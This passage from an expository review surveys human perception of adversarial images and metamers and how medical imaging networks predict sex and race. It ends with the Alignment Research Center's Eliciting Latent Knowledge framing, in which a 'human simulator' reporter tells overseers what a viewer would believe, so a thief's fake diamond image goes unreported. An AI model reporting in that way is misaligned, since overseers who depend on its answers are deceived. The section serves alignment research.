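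Lu and colleagues tested a harder kind of grouping with IllusionBench, a set of 6,874 images in which the parts of a scene are arranged to form one of 16 abstract shapes. People see these shapes easily, but most models responded mainly to the scene. ResNet-50 recognised the hidden shape in 8.7% of images. A version trained on stylised photographs recognised it in 14.3%, despite having a high shape bias on cue-conflict images. The version of the developmental network with the highest shape bias reached 36.2%.

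General-purpose multimodal models did worse than that, even when prompted to look for the shape. GPT-4o recognised 15.2% of the shapes, Gemini 2.0 Flash 21.2% and Llama 4 Scout 12.5%. These models learned from vastly more images than the developmental network, so scale had not produced this skill by early 2025. Their developers have since released newer models, which may do better.

Lu's team then mapped each network's internal activity, placing images close together if the network represented them similarly. Images clustered by scene in an ordinary ResNet-50, in CLIP and in the network trained on stylised photographs. They clustered by hidden shape only in the developmental networks. Such maps can distort distances, so they are a rough guide, but they suggest that the training sequence changed which images the network represents similarly, as well as which label it assigns when two cues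 conflict.

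## What people see in adversarial and network-made images

Researchers often describe adversarial perturbations as imperceptible and the features behind them as incomprehensible to humans. Few researchers have tested either claim on people. The teams that have shown such images to volunteers found that people respond to some perturbations, though usually much more weakly than networks do.

### Brief glimpses of altered photographs

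Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tried to fool people with adversarial examples made for neural networks. They could not compute the gradient of a brain, so they designed each perturbation to fool ten convolutional networks at once. A perturbation that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. They also gave these networks an extra first layer that blurs the outer parts of an image, much as the eye does when a person looks at the centre.

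The 38 participants saw each photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a flickering high-contrast pattern. They then pressed one of two buttons to classify it as a cat or dog, a spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage, depending on the session. The perturbation changed pixel values by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. People could notice a change of this size, but anyone who had time to look could still recognize the object.

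Because any visible noise might make a briefly shown photograph harder to recognise, the researchers added upside-down perturbations to the photographs as a control. Flipping a perturbation kept its contrast and detail but broke its alignment with the picture. The flipped versions had almost no effect on two networks outside the original ten, while the normal attacks fooled those networks 57% to 89% of the time.

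People made more mistakes with the normal perturbations than with the flipped ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the same design and number of participants, and puts the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. In Elsayed and colleagues' published tables, 22 of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs did worse with the normal perturbations than with the flipped ones, as did 16 of the 24 who sorted spiders and snakes.

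A further test checked whether people were responding to the perturbation's direction or only to reduced image quality. The researchers took a photograph of something else, such as an aeroplane, applied a slightly larger perturbation towards "dog", and made people choose between "cat" and "dog". Participants chose the targeted animal more than half the time. Neither answer was correct, so poor image quality can't explain why they favoured the target.

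Elsayed and colleagues concluded that their images fooled people only when time was short. But when Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test with 50 people and no time limit, participants still made errors on 13.5% of images with the normal perturbation and 8.9% of those with the perturbation flipped, a gap about as large as the one for brief glimpses. Veerabadran's team acknowledge that this may simply be because a perturbation fitted to a particular photograph can cover up the parts that distinguish a cat from a dog, while a flipped one falls elsewhere.

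### Choosing between two versions of a photograph

To test smaller perturbations, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked. Pixel values changed by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. Because both versions showed the same object, people could not answer just by naming it. About 390 people took part in each of three experiments, which used several categories. The table uses cats as the example:

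| Photograph | The two versions | Question | Choices in the predicted direction, above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | Pushed towards "cat", or away from it | Which is more like a cat? | 3 to 5 points |
| Another object | Pushed towards "cat", or altered by the same perturbation flipped left to right | Which is more like a cat? | 5 to 7 points |
| Another object | Pushed towards "cat", or towards "truck" | Which is more like a cat? In other blocks, which is more like a truck? | 5 to 7 points |

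Pushing a photograph of a cat towards "cat" might sharpen it, which would explain the first result. In the second experiment, people might have chosen the version that looked more distorted, although a control experiment counted against this. Neither possibility explains the cat and truck experiment, because people's answers about the same two pictures depended on which question they were asked.

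Even a change of two steps, about twice the size of the panda perturbation, reliably affected people's choices. In the cat and truck experiment, people chose the predicted version on 52% of trials at that size, while a network not used to make the perturbations did so on 85.3%. Inattention may have pulled people's score towards 50%, but Veerabadran and colleagues consider this a minor factor.

When people compared two perturbed versions of a photograph, one made with a convolutional network and one with a vision transformer, they more often chose the transformer's as the better match for the target category. The transformer's perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and the transformer had a slightly higher shape bias (46.9% against 41.7%), so its perturbations may have changed contours that people also use. However, when each network's perturbations were tested separately,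 the difference in their effect on people was not statistically reliable.

### Guessing what a machine saw

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked whether people could predict a network's mistakes. They told volunteers that a machine had named each picture, sometimes with surprising results, and asked them to guess the machine's answer. Five of their eight experiments used "fooling images", synthetic patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. One such image is a round golden blob that AlexNet labels a bagel.

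Zhou and Firestone reported that between 81% and 98% of people agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate how often the average person agreed with it:

| Images | Choice | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
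| Fooling patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling patterns | 48 labels, guessing the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling patterns | 48 labels, answering "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static | Which of eight patterns fits the label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | Nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
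| Photographs with a small noisy patch | Machine's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Three-dimensional objects with altered surfaces | Machine's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures differ most when there are 48 labels, because a person who matched the machine on only two of the 48 pictures counted as above chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as agreeing with the machine. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the machine on half the pictures. Still, 10% agreement is nearly five times the chance rate, so people got some information from the patterns.

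#### The choice of answer options

People might pick the machine's label because of no more than a colour or a curve. If the options for a golden blob are "bagel" and "pinwheel", someone can pick "bagel" without thinking the picture looks much like one. Zhou and Firestone anticipated this objection, so they compared the machine's first choice with its second. For the blob, the second choice was "pretzel", another curved golden object.

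Dujmović and colleagues reply that the network's second choice isn't necessarily a good alternative for people, since the network was usually over 99% confident in its first. They picked ten of the patterns and chose alternatives that shared visible features with each. For example, AlexNet labeled a fluorescent orange curve "volcano", and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People's agreement with the network fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5% with these. Guessing would give 25%.

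The researchers chose these alternatives by eye because they fitted the picture, so the test was bound to be hard, but people would pass it easily with a photograph of a real volcano. The result suggests that the patterns help people narrow down the possibilities but not identify a single object.

People's agreement with the network also depended on which pictures the researchers used. For each of ten categories, Dujmović's team compared the pattern that people had rated most like the object with the one rated least like it. The network was equally confident about both, but people agreed with it well above chance on the most similar patterns and below chance on the least similar ones. When the team made their own static-like patterns with a standard gradient attack, agreement was at chance, and no single pattern was reliably above it.

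Transfer between networks did not predict agreement with people either. In another experiment, the team used 20 patterns that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. Two randomly chosen networks agreed on more than 90% of them, but a network and a person agreed on only about 10% when the alternatives were well matched. So networks can share a response that people lack, at least for synthetic patterns.

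#### Eyesight or concepts

Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in the altered panda, but they argue that this may be weak evidence about how people recognise objects. A network receives exact pixel values, while a person sees the picture through a screen and an eye. A very small perturbation may not change the value that a monitor displays. People would then miss it because of the limits of their eyesight or equipment, which fits claim (a) but does not support claim (c), that the network has different categories.

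Limits on what people can see can't explain all the disagreements between people and networks. Dujmović and colleagues point out that the same method produced some patterns that people could match to a label and others that they could not, with no obvious difference in how visible the details were. Networks also make mistakes when someone changes an object's colour or pose, although people can see these changes easily. In those cases, people and networks use different visible evidence, as in claim (b).

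### Model metamers

An adversarial example shows which small changes a network responds to. Researchers can also look for large changes that it ignores, by making a model metamer, an artificial image that produces nearly the same activity in a network as a given photograph. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made them in three steps:

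1. Give the network a photograph and record its activity at one stage.
2. Create a second image from random noise.
3. Keep the network's weights fixed and change the second image's pixels until its activity at that stage nearly matches the first.

The program minimises

$$\frac{\lVert h_k(x')-h_k(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert h_k(x)\rVert_2}$$

where $x$ is the photograph, $x'$ is the new image and $h_k$ gives the activity at stage $k$. All later stages depend only on that activity, so they respond to the two images in nearly the same way, and the network gives both the same label. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if the label did match and the activity was far more similar than for two random photographs.

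The method is similar to the one Ilyas's team used to make their robustified training images, but here the test is whether people recognise the result. If a network discards only details that don't matter to people, its metamer of a dog should still look like some kind of dog, even if people can easily distinguish it from the original photograph.

Groups of about 20 people sorted metamers and natural photographs into 16 categories. Ten networks had been trained with standard methods, five of them on datasets larger than the usual ImageNet collection. Metamers from the early stages of these networks mostly looked like the original photographs, and people recognised them. People recognised fewer metamers from later stages and were near chance on those from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. Their wrong answers on last-stage metamers showed no reliable pattern, so these images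 did not seem to resemble some other object.

Self-supervised networks gave similar results, so category labels are not the cause. Texture bias is not the cause either, since training on Stylized-ImageNet greatly raises shape bias, yet networks trained this way had metamers as hard to recognise as those of standard networks.

#### What other networks recognised

Feather's team also gave each network's metamers to the other networks. The other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50, just as people did. Across 219 stages of various vision models, the metamers people recognised best were also the ones other networks recognised best.

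This counts against one version of claim (c). If networks shared a set of non-human visual concepts, a metamer made from one network should be recognisable to the others. But much of what makes the metamers unrecognisable is specific to a single network. Adversarial perturbations, by contrast, often transfer between networks, so networks can be sensitive to the same small patterns while differing in what they ignore.

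The metamers began as noise, like the samples that Salvatore's team used to measure perceptual manifolds. Standard training does little to determine how a network responds to such images, which could explain why the metamers are so strange even if the network responds sensibly to photographs.

Each person might also have their own metamers, but nobody can record enough of a person's brain activity to make them. Feather and colleagues think networks can avoid such idiosyncratic metamers, because changes to a network's training or design reduced them.

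#### The effect of adversarial training

Adversarial training made late-stage metamers much easier for people to recognise in all five vision networks tested. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. Forcing a standard network's metamers to be smooth did not fully reproduce the improvement, so it wasn't due only to removing speckle. Other networks also recognised the metamers from adversarially trained networks better. Feather's team conclude that adversarial training removes some of a network's individual quirks.

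But people still recognised these late-stage metamers less well than photographs. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, there was no statistically significant link between robustness to attacks and how recognisable the metamers were. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, yet people found metamers from the middle stages of one much easier to recognise. That version filters out fine detail before it shrinks its grid of activity, so that the detail doesn't turn into false coarse patterns. A robust network may classify every slightly altered picture of a dog as a dog and still classify many images as dogs that no person would.

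### Perturbations that change what people see

If adversarially trained networks respond more like people, perturbations made with them should affect people more. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested this in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, using standard and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. They altered photographs from nine animal categories, such as dogs, frogs and crabs. The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then chose one of nine labels without a time limit.

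The researchers measured the perturbation by total distance, with each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. Their main limit was 30. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random noise below 30 hardly affects what people recognise.

Perturbations from the standard network had almost no effect on people's answers. Those from the most effective robust network led people to choose something other than the original animal about 90% of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target animal, under the same limit on the size of the change, had no such effect, so the network's perturbations were a much more efficient way to make a dog look like a bird, for example.

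The results changed little when pictures were shown for anywhere from 100 to 800 milliseconds. The method also worked on ordinary pictures from the internet and social media, for which people chose the target 55% of the time.

Gaziv and colleagues call these paths between categories "wormholes", because a fairly short distance in pixel values leads to a very different perception. But the perturbations are visible. A distance of 30, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, moves each value by about 20 of the 255 steps. This distance is ten times the perturbation budget used to train the network, and the changes are closer to the visible ones in the first experiment by Elsayed's team than to the perturbation of the panda image.

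Whether people made a mistake is also debatable. If enough of a dog's outline now looks like a bird, "bird" may be a reasonable answer. Elsayed and colleagues raised this problem about their own images and addressed it by checking that people with unlimited time still gave the original label. In Gaziv's experiment, people often gave the new label even after a fairly long look. The experiment therefore shows more clearly that people and robust networks use some of the same visible evidence than that adversarial examples fool people.

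The match between people and robust networks was incomplete. A perturbation had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as it disrupted a second, separately trained robust network.

### Why robust networks produce recognisable images

A standard network's gradient with respect to the pixels looks like noise, while a robust network's gradient follows edges and other recognisable parts of the image, according to *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). If an image is changed far enough along a robust network's gradient, it begins to look like the target category.

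Adversarial training makes this more likely because the program can no longer rely on faint speckle, which in a standard network can add up over the whole image to a large change in the score for "bird". A robust network keeps its answer steady under such changes, so the program has to make larger ones that the network still treats as evidence of a bird, such as an outline or a beak. In the Gaussian example described earlier, adversarial training similarly shifted the attack towards the real difference between the categories.

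In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) describe robust training as a prior, an assumption built into training about which features a network should learn. They found that robust networks' representations are approximately invertible, meaning that a program can use the network's activity alone to construct an image that resembles the original. A recognisable metamer is essentially such an image.

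Adversarial training builds in some agreement with human vision, because researchers choose a perturbation budget small enough that they expect people to ignore the changes, then train the network to ignore them too. The lack of speckle in the resulting images is therefore weak evidence that networks discover human features unaided.

But the perturbation budget only specifies which changes a network should ignore. It doesn't require the network to use beaks, and a network could in principle satisfy it by using large patterns that mean nothing to people. The recognisable animals in the images are evidence that the robust network has learned some visible features that people also use, from photographs and labels that people supplied.

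Other ways of making networks robust have a similar effect. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, obtained recognisable images with randomised smoothing, which combines a network's answers for many noisy copies of an image. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the converse by training networks to have gradients that look meaningful to people, and the networks became more robust. The connection is therefore not specific to adversarial training, though it could still come from a shared constraint.

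*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) proposes that robust networks' gradients stay close to the directions in which natural images vary. These gradients resemble the directions a diffusion model uses to turn noise into a picture. If the proposal is right, changing an image along the gradient gives recognisable results because the image stays similar to real photographs. The network would need to have learned a good deal about how photographs look, but it would not need to group or understand objects as people do.

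### Influence and recognition

A perturbation can influence a forced choice without making anyone see the target. In one comparison by Veerabadran's team, people might have to decide which of two pictures of an omelette looks more like a cat. They could choose the predicted picture 52 times out of 100, instead of 50, without anyone seeing a cat. When the researchers showed single images and asked what the object was, people made relatively few mistakes even with changes of 16 steps, whereas networks often switch to the new label.

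Zhou and Firestone make a related distinction between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. An ordinary classifier has to choose a label and can't express this difference, so the forced choice may explain some of its strange answers. But with the competitive labels chosen by Dujmović and colleagues, people often found another object an equally good likeness, which limits this defence.

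How much of a network's sensitivity people share depends on the network and the test. With changes of two steps, people's choices moved 2 percentage points from chance, while the network's moved 35. In the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, the standard network's perturbations had almost no effect on people, but a test with single images and nine labels could easily miss an effect as small as 2 points. With the robust network's larger, visible perturbations, people were about half as sensitive as another robust network.

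These results make claim (a), that models use evidence people cannot see, a matter of degree. Human vision picks up some of the evidence in small perturbations, but people seldom notice it or act on it when they can see the object. It is still unclear whether people could learn to understand that evidence. In the television-static experiment, accuracy rose over the eight trials, which Zhou and Firestone take as a sign that practice helps. But the same eight patterns stayed on screen throughout, so people could also have improved by ruling out the ones they had already matched.

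## Predictive cues in medical images that specialists could not see

Several medical research teams have tried to describe the visual evidence a network uses. In each case, the network predicted something that specialists could not tell from the same image, such as a person's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye or their race from an X-ray. Sex and race are ordinary human categories, and only the evidence used to predict them was unfamiliar. These cases therefore bear on claims (a) and (b), which concern the evidence a model uses, but not on claim (c), which concerns its categories.

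### Sex from retinal photographs

A fundus photograph shows the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Its main landmarks are the blood vessels; the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye; and the macula, which provides sharp central vision. The centre of the macula is the fovea. Ophthalmologists study these photographs for signs of disease, but knew of no way to use them to tell whether a patient was male or female.

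In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on about 1.8 million retinal photographs from 284,335 patients to predict several risk factors for heart disease, including sex. They tested the networks on 12,026 other people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and 999 from EyePACS, an American eye-screening service.

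The networks predicted sex with an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.97 on both test sets. The AUC is the chance that a network gives a higher "male" score to a randomly chosen man's photograph than to a randomly chosen woman's. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020) that nobody had yet replicated the result. Others have since confirmed that networks can predict sex from fundus photographs, usually with lower scores. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues report an AUC of 0.93 on UK Biobank and an accuracy of 78.6% on photographs from elsewhere in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021). *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (2021) reports an AUC of 0.80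 for ordinary clinic patients with a wide range of eye diseases.

### Locating the evidence

Poplin's team first tried attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a prediction. Ophthalmologists reviewed 100 photographs for each prediction without knowing what the network was predicting. For sex, the maps mainly highlighted the optic disc. But the maps came from separate, smaller networks, which may not use the same evidence as the networks that scored 0.97.

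In *Interpretable gender classification from retinal fundus images using BagNets* (2021), Ilanchezian, Kobak and colleagues classified gender with a BagNet, a network that scores each small patch of an image separately. It did about as well as a standard network, so the task does not seem to require the overall layout of the retina. Patches from the optic disc mostly counted as evidence for "male" and patches from the macula as evidence for "female".

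*AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) found a similar division in people with diabetic eye disease, using 2,967 photographs of men and women matched for age, ethnicity and severity of disease. The maps highlighted the macula in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. Korot and colleagues' network also did worse when the fovea was diseased, which would make sense if some of the evidence of sex is in the fovea.

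The agreement between methods is encouraging, but the methods only locate the evidence. An ophthalmologist who knows that it is in the macula still doesn't know whether to look at the macula's colour, its texture or the vessels around it.

### Turning maps into measurements

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used such maps only as a source of ideas, which they then tested on new photographs. They worked in four phases:

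1. They developed a network to classify sex using 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes. Its AUC was 0.658 on test photographs from one source and 0.728 on those from another.
2. They made attention maps and also changed photographs to make the network's "male" or "female" response as strong as possible. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc. From these observations, the team wrote down 14 specific hypotheses.
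3. They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs. Nine showed a significant difference between men and women.
4. They retested those nine on another 400 photographs, correcting for the number of tests. Five held up.

The last two phases guard against chance findings. If 14 independent tests each have a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 51%, even when the sexes do not differ.

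Each hypothesis had to be precise enough for a program to measure. For example, the team predicted that the area around the optic disc would be darker in men. They defined this area as a ring from the edge of the disc to 1.4 times its radius, and calculated its average brightness:

$$B=\frac{\sum_{x,y}P_{x,y}\,\bar G_{x,y}}{\sum_{x,y}P_{x,y}}$$

Here $P_{x,y}$ is 1 for pixels inside the ring and 0 elsewhere, and $\bar G_{x,y}$ is the brightness of the grey-scale photograph after the program has shifted its average to 0.5. The shift prevents a photograph that is dark overall from counting as one with a dark ring.

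The ring was darker in men. The other four confirmed differences were in the retinal vessels. Men's vessels had a greater total length, more branches and more branching points, and they covered more of the upper quadrant of the retina nearest the temple. These four measurements probably overlap, since a longer network of vessels tends to have more branches, so the five findings may amount to only two or three separate cues.

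These cues are all easy to describe in familiar terms, but the tests show only that they differ between men's and women's eyes. Delavari's team did not test whether removing a cue from the photographs changed the network's predictions, so the network may have relied on something else correlated with that cue.

#### Teaching the cues to people

Delavari and colleagues then tested 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images. In each trial, participants saw retinal photographs of a man and a woman side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose which was the man's. Before training, the ophthalmologists chose correctly 51.6% of the time and the others 52.0%, neither reliably better than guessing.

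In about 15 minutes of training, participants watched a short presentation on the new cues and then practised on 50 pairs, learning the right answer after each. The ophthalmologists averaged 74.3% during practice. When they retook the original test without feedback, they did significantly better than before training, with an effect size of 2.63 (researchers usually call 0.8 large). According to Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024), the non-experts improved too, so using the cues does not seem to require medical knowledge.

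The ophthalmologists' eyesight had not changed in those 15 minutes, so at least some of the evidence must already have been visible to them. This fits claim (b) better than claim (a). It is not entirely clear which cues they learned, because feedback alone during the practice trials might have taught them differences that were not in the presentation. Testing a group that practised with feedback but did not see the presentation would help to separate the effects of feedback and presentation.

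### Before-and-after images

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) generated pictures of the same eye or chest with one property changed at a time, instead of asking researchers to guess from a map. They applied this four-step method to eight predictions, using retinal photographs, photographs of the outside of the eye, and chest X-rays.

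Researchers first train a classifier and check that it predicts the label well on new images. A classifier that predicted sex from UK Biobank photographs had an AUC of 0.939.

Second, they train an image generator called StylEx on the same photographs. It turns each photograph into a list of numbers and reconstructs the photograph from the list. The generator is trained to make the reconstruction look like the original and to make the classifier respond to both in the same way. Without the second requirement, the generator might leave out a subtle detail that the classifier uses.

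Third, a program changes one number in the list at a time and measures how far the classifier's prediction moves. For number $i$, the effect is

$$\Delta_i=C\big(G(s+k\sigma_i e_i)\big)-C\big(G(s)\big)$$

where $s$ is the list, $G$ the generator and $C$ the classifier's prediction. The program changes only number $i$ (that is the role of $e_i$), by a fixed multiple $k$ of its usual spread $\sigma_i$. It repeats this over many photographs and keeps the numbers that often move the prediction by more than 0.15. It drops any that push the prediction in opposite directions.

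Finally, the researchers show a panel an animation of one image as the property increases and decreases. A clinician describes what changes. The whole panel, which also includes engineers and social scientists, then discusses why the change might help predict the label.

#### What counted as success

Lang's team included some predictions for which specialists already knew the signs. The generated images showed spoke-like opacities for cataracts and an enlarged left side of the heart for abnormal chest X-rays. Recovering these known signs is good evidence that the method can find real ones. For less familiar cues, success meant that the panel could describe the change and propose an explanation for later studies to test.

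Some of the cues had little to do with biology. A classifier that predicted low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia, from photographs of the outer eye responded to thicker eyeliner, a visible cue that nobody would have thought to use. Thicker eyeliner also raised the predicted probability that the patient was female, and low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age. The panel concluded that make-up was probably a confounder, associated with low haemoglobin in these photographs without being a sign of it.

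For sex, the method found that more visible vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina, made the classifier more likely to predict "male". Earlier research had suggested the opposite. The panel suspected that short-sightedness or eye pigmentation might differ between the men and women in this collection, in which case the cue might not work elsewhere.

This cue is not on Delavari's list, which covers the retina's own vessels and the ring around the optic disc. Both lists could be right, because a network can combine many weak cues and the teams used different networks, photographs and methods. A convincing explanation would need to show both that a cue differs between real eyes, as Delavari's measurements do, and that the classifier responds when the cue changes, as Lang's images do.

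Increasing one number in the image generator may also change the picture in more than one way, and the classifier might respond to a faint change while the panel describes a more obvious one that comes with it. Adversarial examples make this possibility hard to ignore because they show that classifiers can respond to changes people barely notice. To rule it out, researchers could take real photographs, measure the property the panel named, and check that it predicts the classifier's answers.

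In some cases the panel could see the change in the animation but could not describe it clearly or explain it. Making a cue visible therefore does not always give people a concept of it.

### Race from X-rays

Attempts to explain how networks predict race have been less successful. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race (Asian, Black or White). They used three collections of chest X-rays from about 209,000 patients in total, as well as CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck. They treat race as a social category, not a biological one. Radiologists generally believe they cannot tell a patient's race from such images.

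On chest X-rays, AUCs ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, even when the test images came from a different hospital. They were 0.87 to 0.96 for whole CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

#### Explanations tested

Gichoya's team tested possible explanations in two ways. They tried to predict race from a suspected factor alone, without the image, and they removed a factor from the image to see whether the network still succeeded:

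| Suspected factor | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | Factor alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | Factors alone | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | Factor alone | 0.61 or lower |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build together | Factors alone | 0.64–0.65 |
| Bone density | X-ray with its brightest areas dimmed | 0.95–0.96 |

The low scores in the first four rows show that these records could not explain the network's performance. The high score in the last row suggests the network did not need bone density, although Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge some bone may still have been visible.

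These tests do not fully rule out body composition or disease as cues. An X-ray shows how fat and muscle are distributed, which might reveal more than body mass index, a single number. Disease may also matter more than the diagnoses suggest, since a network trained on a set with diseases balanced between the groups had an AUC of only 0.75. However, balancing a dataset often makes it smaller, which could also lower the score.

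#### Filtering, blurring and cropping

Gichoya's team trained and tested networks on filtered X-rays to find out whether the predictive cues were in broad structures or fine detail. A low-pass filter keeps gradual changes in brightness and removes fine detail, and a high-pass filter does the reverse. Networks trained on low-pass images did well until the images were obviously blurred. Networks trained on high-pass images still did well when the radiologists on the team could no longer recognize the images as X-rays.

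Adding noise to the test images lowered the AUC to 0.74–0.80, and blurring them lowered it to 0.64–0.72. Networks trained on images of only 4×4 pixels still did better than chance.

The high-pass result supports claim (a), since specialists could recognise nothing in those images. But it shows only that a network can learn from fine detail alone. A network trained on ordinary X-rays might mostly use something else. The retraining experiment by Mouton's team has the same limitation.

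The evidence of race was also spread across the image. In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the same study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) divided each X-ray into nine squares. Removing any one square left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91. Using only one square gave an AUC of 0.87 or 0.88 for the top row, 0.81 or 0.82 for the middle row, and between 0.60 and 0.75 for the bottom row. Only squares in the top row were nearly as good as the whole image, although the published paper says this was true of single squares in most cases.

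#### Image acquisition and other causes

Hospitals might take X-rays differently for different groups of patients, for example by using portable machines for those too ill to stand. Gichoya and colleagues considered this unlikely to be the main reason networks could predict a patient's race, because the networks could also do so on images from a single machine or a single hospital. They assumed that two of their collections came from hospitals that imaged patients the same way regardless of race.

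Lang's team cast some doubt on that assumption. They trained a classifier to identify Black patients from X-rays in MIMIC, one of the two collections, and reached an AUC of 0.961. In their generated images, the prediction "Black" became more likely when the bones stood out more, the upper lungs had less volume, and the collarbones were lower. Collarbones look higher in X-rays from portable machines, and in this collection the ratio of White to Black patients was higher for portable X-rays than for standard ones. The classifier may therefore have learned partly from how hospital staff took the X-ray.

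The panel also considered the lung cue a likely confounder. It warned against treating the bone cue as biological, because bone density also depends on people's surroundings and living conditions. The bone cue is compatible with Gichoya's results if a network uses bones when they are clear and other evidence otherwise.

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports a different result for ultrasound videos of the heart: networks predicted age and sex well at more than one institution, but their predictions of race were less accurate and often failed to generalise. The researchers concluded that the networks were predicting known confounders and inferring race from those. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs*, found that models can learn race or ethnicity even without images, from vital signs alone. Doctors know what each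 vital sign means, but a combination of them can reveal something that doctors would not expect from any one.

### How much the named cues explain

Delavari and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a team led by Yamashita compared about 40 measurements of men's and women's retinas. Together, the measurements that differed predicted sex with 77.9% accuracy. This figure is not directly comparable to Poplin's AUC of 0.97, but if the network's scores for men and women form two bell curves of equal width, that AUC corresponds to an accuracy of about 91%. These measurements would then achieve roughly two thirds of the network's improvement over guessing.

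That estimate is probably too high. The two teams used different photographs, and Delavari's team points out that Yamashita's team did not correct for testing so many measurements on the same data. Yamashita's team also chose the measurements from clinical knowledge, so a network might reach the same answer another way.

The teaching experiment allows a more direct comparison, because an AUC measures how often a network would pick the man's eye from a pair, which is the task the ophthalmologists did. They scored 74.3% during practice, slightly above the 0.728 that Delavari's own network achieved on its better test set. People therefore did about as well as the network that had suggested the cues, although the photographs may have differed in difficulty. But that network was weak. The best networks reach 0.97, perhaps partly by using cues that Delavari's network never learned, which people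 could not learn from training on its cues.

Predicting race from all the recorded factors together gave an AUC of at most 0.65, compared with more than 0.95 from the X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues could not identify any image feature that explained the difference. Lang's three cues begin to explain it, but two of them may be specific to the collection, and the bones cannot be essential if dimming them hardly affected performance.

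Finding the cues took far more work than teaching them. Delavari's team needed three separate sets of photographs, a second network to trace the vessels, and an ophthalmologist to supervise the marking of the optic disc and fovea. Lang's team had to train a new generator for each kind of image, which takes a lot of data and computing time, and then convene a panel to interpret its output. StylEx also works best on standardised images such as X-rays and retinal photographs, and can perform poorly on pictures that vary widely in background, angle and distance, as most ImageNet photographs do.

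## What the evidence means for translating a vision model's knowledge

People can understand a retinal network's answer without understanding its evidence, because the researchers supplied the categories "male" and "female", which are ordinary words. A model that learns only to predict what a camera will show has no list of human labels, so someone has to work out which parts of its internal activity correspond to the things people ask about. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

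### Two ways to answer a question

Christiano and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which the AI system and the person each represent the world as a Bayes net, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which. One variable in the person's net might be the diamond's location. The AI system uses the first part of a video and a plan of action to work out probabilities for its own variables, then predicts the rest of the video. A separate program called the reporter reads the system's internal activity and answers questions in words.

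They want the reporter to be a direct translator. For each human variable $h_i$, a direct translator applies some function $T_i$ to the system's variables $z$:

$$h_i=T_i(z)$$

A human simulator uses only the first part of the video $v_1$, the plan $a$ and the predicted second part $\hat v_2$. It calculates what a person who saw all three would conclude:

$$h_i=H_i(v_1,a,\hat v_2)$$

If a thief leaves a convincing picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the predicted video shows a diamond, so the human simulator answers that the diamond is in the vault. The direct translator reads the variables the system used to predict the picture, so it answers that the diamond is gone.

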